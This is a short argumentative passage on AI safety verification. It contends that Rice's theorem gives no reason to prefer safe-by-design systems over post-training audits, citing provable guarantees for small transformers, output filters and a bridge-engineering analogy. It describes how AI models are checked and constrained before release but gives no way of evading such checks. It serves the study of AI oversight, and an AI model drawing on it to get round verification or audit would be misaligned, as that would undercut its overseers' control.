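Rice's theorem gives no reason to prefer design to later checks, although Melo and colleagues present undecidability as one and say that it reinforces Tegmark and Omohundro's case for building safe systems from the ground up. An algorithm that judged every proposed design correctly would be a universal verifier, just like an algorithm that judged every finished model correctly, and both are impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular model, and a checker can verify such a proof in the same way whether someone wrote it before or after training.

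The examples also don't separate cleanly into design and audit. Developers can add the output filter to a model long after training it. Gross and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for small transformers by studying them after training. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI at its core, and that the AI may even remain uninterpretable. Melo and colleagues favor research on new architectures over research on interpreting trained models, but one of Tegmark and Omohundro's two routes to verified code relies on interpretability to extract what a trained network has learned.

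Design has a practical advantage because a developer can change a model that the verifier rejects, whereas an auditor usually has to judge the model as it is. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4%. Engineers achieved this by using designs they could analyse, without a method for judging every possible structure. An auditor who can require a filter, a time limit or restricted permissions before release has much of the same advantage as the developer.
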